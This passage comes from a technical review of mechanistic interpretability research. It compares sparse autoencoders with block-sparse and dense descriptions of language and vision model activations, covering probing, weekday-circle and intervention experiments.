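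Two measurements conflict with the assumption. First, the intrinsic dimension of activations (the number of quantities that vary locally) rises with position in the text, so later tokens seem to need more concepts than earlier ones. This is a problem for any model with a fixed number of active units, and for a dense model whose fixed $r$ is too small for the later tokens. Second, projecting an activation onto the span of the 500 preceding ones captures up to 80 per cent of its variance. The projection uses 500 coefficients fitted to the activation itself, so this figure is an upper limit on what a linear forecast could achieve. In 2,304 dimensions, 500 random vectors would capture 22 per cent of a random activation's variance.

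Lubana and colleagues use this dependence to split each activation into two parts,

$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

An attention mechanism computes the *predictable* code $z_p$ as a weighted average of transformed earlier activations. The weights come from comparing those activations with $x_t$, so the predictable part is what can be reconstructed of $x_t$ from the context, not a forecast made without seeing $x_t$. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder as the *novel* code $z_n$, and only this code has to be sparse.

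They trained the model on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, and evaluated the two parts on three kinds of text.

| Text | Share of length, predictable part | Variance explained, predictable part | Variance explained, novel part | Both parts | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76% | 11% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| Web text | 81% | 17% | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Code | 74% | 14% | 65% | 75% | 75% |

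The predictable part accounts for most of the activation's length but little of its variance, probably because much of it is nearly constant. If an activation is always $(2, 1)$ or $(2, -1)$, the first coordinate has 80 per cent of the squared length and none of the variance. An ordinary SAE can represent a constant with the fixed vector in its decoder, so the predictable part's share of squared length greatly overstates how much varying structure is dense.

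The rest of the predictable part varies, but slowly. Lubana and colleagues divided the activations into slow and fast components with equal energy and compared the codes with each, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow component and 0.18 for the fast one, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Three ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow component and 0.54 for the fast one, so they capture some of the slow component but mix the two. In 50 artificial stories, tokens from the same event also had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events, even after the researchers subtracted the mean.

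The split into predictable and novel parts makes the code easier to interpret, but its reconstruction explains at most one percentage point more variance than that of a BatchTopK SAE. The boundary between the parts also depends on training. On web text, the predictable part explains 40 per cent of the variance when the model has only that part, but 17 per cent when the model also has the novel part. At least some of the variance can therefore belong to either part.

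This dense part also differs from the fixed one in the formula $x = Uc + \ldots$ because it is built from earlier text. An average over 50 tokens can contain up to 1,000 concepts even if each token's code is sparse, with only 20 active concepts. Some of the density in language activations may accumulate this way, and the retraining experiment cannot distinguish it from a fixed dense core.

### A dense core, large blocks or an artefact

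Three readings of the dense latents make different predictions.

| Experiment | Dense core plus sparse blocks | A few large blocks that are nearly always on | Artefact of SAE training | Result on Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the dense subspace and retrain | Few dense latents return | Few return | New ones form elsewhere | Few return |
| Compare layers | The same subspace can persist | The same subspace can persist | No reason for overlap | Strong overlap in layers 10 to 22 |
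| Remove the component from the network | Large effect | Large effect while the block is on | Little effect | Large effect |
| Measure the component's length on each token | Almost never near zero | Near zero on some tokens | No clear prediction | Not measured |

The first three rows are evidence against the dense part being purely an artefact, though the removal result applies to the bottleneck's component, not to the dense latents themselves. They support adding a dense part to the sparse description, at least for this model. None of them shows whether that part is a core or a set of blocks that are nearly always on.

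The moment test would not help much here either. For a Gaussian block that is active on 95 per cent of tokens, the kurtosis is $3/0.95 = 3.16$ and the co-activation ratio is 1.05, compared with 3 and 1 for a dense core. Variation in the overall length of activations could easily produce differences this small.

The length of the component should distinguish a Gaussian core from a block much better. With the 24 coordinates rescaled to unit variance, the squared length of a Gaussian core averages 24 and falls below 6 on only about 7 tokens in 100,000. For a block that is off on 5 per cent of tokens, it falls below 6 on about 5,000 in 100,000, as long as interference from the sparse part is small. The tokens with short components would also show what switches the block off. Several smaller blocks that switch off at different times would be harder to detect because the total length would rarely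 be close to zero, so the test should also check for groups of coordinates that are near zero together.

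## Probing and intervention experiments

Probes test whether the parts of a description correspond to concepts, and interventions test whether the network uses them. Compression measurements do not answer either question.

### What a probe can decide

As the French example showed, a linear probe on the whole activation can succeed under every rival description. Limiting the probe to a few dimensions does not help, because a linear probe already reads only one direction, that of its weight vector. Finding a single learned block that predicts the concept about as well is more informative, because the autoencoder learned the block without labels. This holds only if the researcher chooses the block on one set of data and measures its accuracy on another. Failing to find such a block is weaker evidence, because a concept may depend on many simpler features that each have their own block. Whether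 a headline ran on the front page may be such a concept.

Fel and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the vision model DINOv3. For each ImageNet class, they chose the block whose code best detects the class and compared it with the best SAE latent. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of class members detected. The blocks did better at every number of active units, and the margin grew with block size. However, larger blocks also have more active coordinates for the same number of active units, so the comparison favours them.

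They also rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun. The code length of one block followed scene brightness, and that of another followed the amount of shadow. Both blocks were active on all twelve objects, so they respond to lighting rather than to a particular shape.

### Sparse probing on 113 data sets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE latents are better inputs for a probe than the raw activation. They collected 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it mentions a living room. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines applied five methods to the raw activations: logistic regression,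 regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For each data set, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 data sets, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

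This alone is weak evidence about sparsity. The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they contain no information that the activation lacks. SAE probes can outperform probes on the raw activation only by making a concept easier to learn, and that helps little when there are a thousand examples.

With few examples, a sparse dictionary that contains the right direction should help a lot. Suppose that two classes differ by four standard deviations along one direction and that the noise is equal in all 3,584 dimensions. A simple probe on the raw activation uses the difference between the class averages as its weights. With $n$ examples per class, it separates the classes by about

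$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{2 \cdot 3584}{16\,n}}}$$

standard deviations. For $n = 16$ this is 0.74, which gives an AUC of 0.70. A latent that reads the correct direction has an AUC of 0.998, and 16 examples per class are enough to pick it out from 16,000 others. For $n = 512$, the raw probe reaches 0.98. In real activations the variance is concentrated in fewer directions, which narrows the gap but should not remove it at the smallest sizes.

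Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any of the 20 training-set sizes they tried, between 2 and 1,024 examples, or at any of 19 ratios of positive to negative examples. When they flipped up to half of the training labels at random, logistic regression on raw activations was also better on average. The core results held on Llama-3.1-8B.

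For most of these concepts, then, the SAE probably had no single latent that corresponds cleanly to the concept. Probes with more latents did better, which also suggests this. The concepts may be composites of several features, the SAE may have split them across latents, or the network may represent them densely. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, but a version with blocks could test for splitting. If the SAE split a concept, a single block should predict it from few labels where a single latent fails.

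SAE probes also often generalised worse on eight data sets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight latents in a probe by how relevant their descriptions were. For the living-room question, the least relevant latent was about materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on this data set and by 0.052 on another. For a third, about whether a historical figure was a politician, they conclude that the probe needs all eight latents. But they report in the text that pruning raised the AUC by 0.077, which would suggest the opposite.

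### A test for irreducible features

By the criterion of Engels and colleagues, a concept needs a block only if it does not split into parts that are independent or never occur together. Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations,

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b),$$

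and is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line (or, in higher dimensions, around a hyperplane),

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\!\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right),$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in their tests. It is high if one part of the feature is often zero while the other is active. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M$.

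Some idealised examples in a plane show how the indices behave:

| Distribution | $S$ | $M_{0.1}$ | Reducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.08 | Yes, into independent parts |
| Two equally common features on separate axes, never active together | 1 bit | at least 0.50 | Yes, as a mixture |
| Circle with points everywhere | no upper limit | 0.22 | No |
| Seven equally likely points on a circle | 1.95 bits | 0.29 | No |

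The last two rows have similar mixture indices, and both count as irreducible. The test can therefore show that representing the weekdays requires a plane, but not whether the network uses the positions between the days.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by clustering SAE latents with similar decoder directions. They connected any two directions whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. Seven weekday latents evenly spaced on a circle have a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours, so a threshold below that joins them all through a chain, even though some point in nearly opposite directions. Engels and colleagues then reconstructed activations from each cluster alone and applied the indices to pairs of principal components.

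This procedure found circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. GPT-2's weekday cluster had a higher $S$ and a lower $M$ than typical clusters. Engels and colleagues intervened on the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved calendar problems, and concluded that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks. The circles are strong examples of concepts that occupy a plane, but a search for striking cases does not show how common such concepts are.

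### Seven weekdays or one circle

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether language models treat the weekday circle, the standard example of a multidimensional feature, as continuous. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and their main results come from Llama. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average layer 2 activations for the seven days, moved the activation along the curve in equal steps, and measured the change in later layers and in the output.

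The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues also computed how strongly layer 28 responds to small changes in any direction at layer 2. The response was weakest at the seven weekdays, and these low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around naturally occurring activations, so the pattern suggests seven separate states. Part of the effect in the output arises because there are seven weekday tokens, but a weaker sevenfold pattern remained after the researchers removed those tokens from the output distribution.

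They also looked for inputs that fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle. In sentences such as "It was 9 am on Monday", 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. A step of the same size outside the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed the prediction by one or two hours.

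The block description in the toy example predicted that angles between two days should act as times between them, but this prediction fails in Llama's early layers. A spoke is a half-line, which is what one nonnegative SAE latent represents. If only seven states occur, single directions also give a shorter code, because using seven latents instead of one block adds $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits to the label, while the block's second coordinate takes about 7 bits.

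Later layers may differ. Moving the activation around a circle fitted at layer 28 gave a smoother response, and Engels and colleagues found the intermediate position for "very late on" at layer 30 of Mistral 7B. Layers this close to the output mostly represent the next-token prediction, which can shift gradually from one day to another.

One result supports the view that an activation is a sum of separate parts. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday and replaced the last word with each of the other six days. Changing the context shifted all seven activations together but did not rotate them around the circle. This is what we would expect if the context and the weekday contribute separately.

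They also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle in its computation.

### SASA against SAEs on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared their block model, SASA, with three kinds of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each model has 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active coordinates per token, which for SASA means 20 active blocks of size six. The results are averages over three seeds.

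| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The *language modelling score* measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when a reconstruction replaces the activation. It is 100 per cent if the loss doesn't change and 0 per cent if the loss is as high as when the activation is set to zero. SASA scores 98.7 per cent and the SAE 99.7, so SASA increases the loss about four times as much. If GPT-2's normal loss were 3.9 nats and zeroing the activation raised it to 10.8 (uniform guessing), SASA would add 0.09 nats per token and the SAE 0.02.

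In a separate comparison with 12,288 directions, SASA needed 240 active coordinates to reach a score of 99.3 per cent, whereas a TopK SAE reached 99.2 per cent with 60. At 7 bits per value, plus the bits that identify the active units, SASA's code takes about 1,960 bits and the SAE's about 960. In this comparison, blocks therefore needed about twice as many bits as single directions to preserve GPT-2's predictions about equally well. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, since SASA had normalised inputs and the SAEs did not.

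*Member prediction* tests whether units that detect a family of concepts also encode which member is present. For each of ten families, such as weekdays, colours and countries, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the one SASA block or up to six SAE latents that best detected the family. A linear classifier then predicted the member from the values of the selected units.

The selection rule puts the SAE at a disadvantage. A unit must be active on at least half of the family's examples, so a latent that responds only to Monday cannot qualify if all weekdays are equally common. Yet seven such latents, one for each day, would identify the day perfectly. With a 12,288-direction dictionary and 30 active latents, raising the limit from 6 to 24 latents left the TopK SAE's accuracy unchanged at 51.6 per cent, probably because few latents met the criteria. In the main comparison, the larger limit reduced SASA's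 lead from 17 points to 8 (94.8 against 86.7 per cent). The result shows that a SASA block usually stores the family and the member together, which is convenient for a researcher, but not that SAEs fail to separate the members.

*Absorption* occurs when the main latent for a general property stays off because a more specific latent represents that property instead. For example, a latent for words that start with "s" might be inactive on "short" because a latent for that word already includes the first letter. Dalili and Mahdavi measure how much of the property other units supply when the main units don't fully represent it. For concept families, they compare a whole six-dimensional block with single latents, which gives the block an advantage because a larger unit has more ways to stay active. With blocks of size two, SASA's family absorption rose to 43.4 per cent, close to the best SAE's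 46.4. Most of the gain therefore depends on the size of the unit. Grouping SAE latents into sets of six and scoring each set as one unit would show whether blocks have any advantage beyond their size.

The first-letter test scores individual coordinates for every model, which makes it fairer but less favourable to SASA. SASA had the lowest mean absorption in four of the nine settings tested (three dictionary sizes at three sparsity levels). For families, its mean absorption was lowest in all nine, though in one by only half a percentage point.

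*Automated interpretability* measures how well a language model can predict when a unit is active from a written description of the unit. SASA scored three to five points below the SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block with several related values is harder to summarise in one description. The score also uses only the length of the block's contribution, so it leaves out the position inside the block, which is the information blocks are meant to add. Scores for trained and random networks also overlap, which is another reason not to give this difference much weight.

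Some blocks represent more than one concept. One GPT-2 block responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in a separate region of the block. These categories rarely occur on the same token, so the block may be a mixture of several features by the criterion of Engels and colleagues. Dalili and Mahdavi also plot the block's months on a circle, but they fitted the projection to produce that circle. Such a fit to twelve average codes, one per month, in six dimensions would explain about 55 per cent of the variance even if the codes were random.

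On Mistral 7B, SASA had a slightly better language modelling score than a published SAE (95.1 against 94.1 per cent) with far fewer active coordinates (80 against 285). Its mean first-letter absorption was also lower (25.9 against 66.1 per cent). The published SAE is an older ReLU model with a different dictionary size and training run, so the matched comparison on GPT-2 is more reliable.

### When a small change in meaning changes the active set

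If an activation is a sum of concepts, describing an object in more detail should add active units without removing the existing ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this using the set of SAE latents active on a word. In artificial data with 70 known features, sufficiently wide SAEs passed the test, since the set active for two features together was close to the union of their separate sets.

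For natural language, they built 200 sequences of phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", with up to five adjectives before each noun. They compared the latents on the noun itself using the *lost-latent rate*,

$$\frac{|A_0 \setminus A_k|}{|A_0|},$$

where $A_0$ is the active set without adjectives and $A_k$ the set with $k$ of them. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the rate should be close to zero. Instead, Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between the change in the active set and the change that people would see in the concept. They conclude that SAE latents do not combine like items in a bag outside idealised settings.

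They also tested whether overlap between active sets matches human categories, mainly on Gemma 3 270M. The sets recovered broad categories such as birds, but no better than the model's dense activations. The sets' ranking of typical and unusual members was almost unrelated to human judgements. These results reveal little about sparsity, because the dense activations also fail to match human rankings and the sets partly follow the model's own similarities.

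Blocks would avoid one cause of lost latents. If an adjective moves a concept to a different point within its subspace, an SAE that covers the subspace with many latents has to deactivate one latent and activate another, whereas a block stays active and only its code changes. SASA's results on concept families are consistent with this. With SASA, all the main units for a family were inactive and another unit was active instead in 10.9 per cent of cases, compared with 25.0 per cent for the best SAE.

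Other causes of failure would remain. Bolik and colleagues note that an SAE with a fixed number of active latents cannot pass the test, because every new latent must replace an old one. The same is true of SASA on GPT-2 and of two of the three BSF designs. If 20 blocks are active on the noun and an adjective brings in three new ones, at least three of the original 20 (15 per cent) must switch off. A block model with a threshold can add blocks without removing any. It can still lose blocks if it normalises its inputs, because normalising shrinks the original component by 29 per cent when one of equal length is added at right angles to it.

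The network may also represent "yellow shovel" differently from the sum of "yellow" and "shovel". In that case the active set should change, and the assumption that meanings are additive is wrong for both latents and blocks. Running the adjective test on a threshold BSF and an SAE with $b = 1$ would show how much of the instability comes from splitting.

### Removing and adding blocks

Dalili and Mahdavi ran the most detailed interventions on blocks in a language model, using SASA on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Their prompts give a sentence and then repeat it up to the month or weekday, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At the position of the first month or weekday name, they removed the part of the activation in one block's eight-dimensional subspace, then measured the total probability the model gave to all month names or all weekday names.

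| Removed from the activation | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Block that best detects the concept | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Next-best block for the concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random eight-dimensional subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Random vector as long as the removed part | 86.2% | 89.7% |

The controls show that the selected subspace matters for these predictions, because other changes of the same size did not have the same effect. The remaining 41 and 45 per cent could come from other blocks, or from information that earlier layers had already copied to later words.

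For the opposite test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added a vector from the block. At twice its normal strength, the vector raised the probability of month names from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent and of weekday names from 5.0 to 80.1 per cent. The controls reached at most 11.3 per cent. The month vector also raised the probability of month names in sentences written for weekdays, from 0.6 to 56.8 per cent.

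Adding one vector doesn't test whether the concept needs a block. Dalili and Mahdavi averaged the block's contribution over many names, so the circular arrangement of the months largely cancels and the vector mostly contains what the names have in common. A single SAE latent for "month" could have the same effect. Their measure also counts all months together, so it can't show whether the position inside the block selects a particular month. They also report that moving activations around the rings changes the probabilities of individual days and months, which tests the block's internal structure more directly.

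Fel and colleagues steered within blocks in SDXL, a text-to-image model. For example, they prompted it for a picture of a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen value during four generation steps. For hats, men and coffee, they fitted a grid to the activations in each block and generated one image for each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images, and distant points gave different versions of the same concept.

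These blocks have 16 dimensions and the steering moves through many positions inside them, so the experiment uses their internal geometry, unlike adding one averaged vector. But the evidence consists of selected images. Fel and colleagues report no score for how well the images match the intended concept and no comparison with SAE latents or random subspaces. They also assume, without measuring it, that movement within a block stays close to natural activations. The test used to find steps between weekdays would also work here, by measuring how much the image changes for equal steps through the block.

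Jerpelea and Ananthram got a less clear result when they removed blocks from DINOv3 and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Their BSFs had blocks of size three with $k = 64$. The blocks affected the features they represented, but most features were split over several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect. They give no figures for this experiment.

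The two vision results are compatible because adding a feature and removing one test different things. Changing one block can be enough to push a picture towards a different pretzel even if other blocks also represent pretzels, but removing a feature requires finding every block that represents it. If three blocks at right angles share a feature equally, removing one leaves 82 per cent of the feature's length. Fel and colleagues also chose blocks with an interpretable effect, whereas Jerpelea and Ananthram worked from a preset list of features. The splitting may partly come from the high number of active blocks, $k$, since a larger $k$ made splitting worse in their synthetic data.

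### From one subspace to the whole state

Steering would also work in a dense network. Suppose that $x = Uc$, with every coordinate always in use, and that later layers compute the probability of a month from $w \cdot x$ for some fixed vector $w$. Removing a subspace that contains $w$ sets $w \cdot x$ to zero, and adding a positive multiple of $w$ raises it. Both interventions would work as they did in Mistral 7B, even though the state is not sparse. The month block also covers only 8 of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, so the experiment does not show how the others are organised.

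Block sparsity also predicts that a concept's block should be off when the input doesn't contain the concept. Its subspace should then contain only interference, which for random directions is about 0.2 per cent of the activation's squared length, so removing that subspace should leave the network's whole output almost unchanged. In a dense model, the same coordinates would still be in use, and removing them could damage the output. One of the controls tested a small part of this prediction and found that removing the weekday block from month prompts lowered the probability of months by only 1.4 points. A full test would remove each of many blocks from text without its concept and measure the change in the prediction of every next token.

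The language modelling score measures the effect of replacing the whole activation with a sum of a few blocks. SASA's 98.7 per cent on GPT-2 is therefore broader evidence for block sparsity than steering is. But the SAEs scored higher with the same number of active coordinates, and the comparison includes no dense model.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared how well a dense model and a sum of subspaces reconstruct GPT-2 activations. They divided activations from layer 7 into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional PCA to each cluster. Projecting each new activation jointly onto up to 16 of these subspaces captured 84.0 per cent of the variance, compared with 74.5 per cent for an ordinary PCA with 256 components. Both methods use at most 256 coordinates per activation.

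The code for a sum of subspaces must also record which 16 subspaces it uses. This takes about 83 bits, about the same as 12 more PCA components at 7 bits each, and those components could raise the PCA to at most 78.0 per cent. The subspace code is therefore shorter if its directions are stored once for millions of activations. If they are stored for only the 120,000 training activations, they add about 420 bits per activation, compared with 26 for the PCA, and the published figures don't show which code is shorter.
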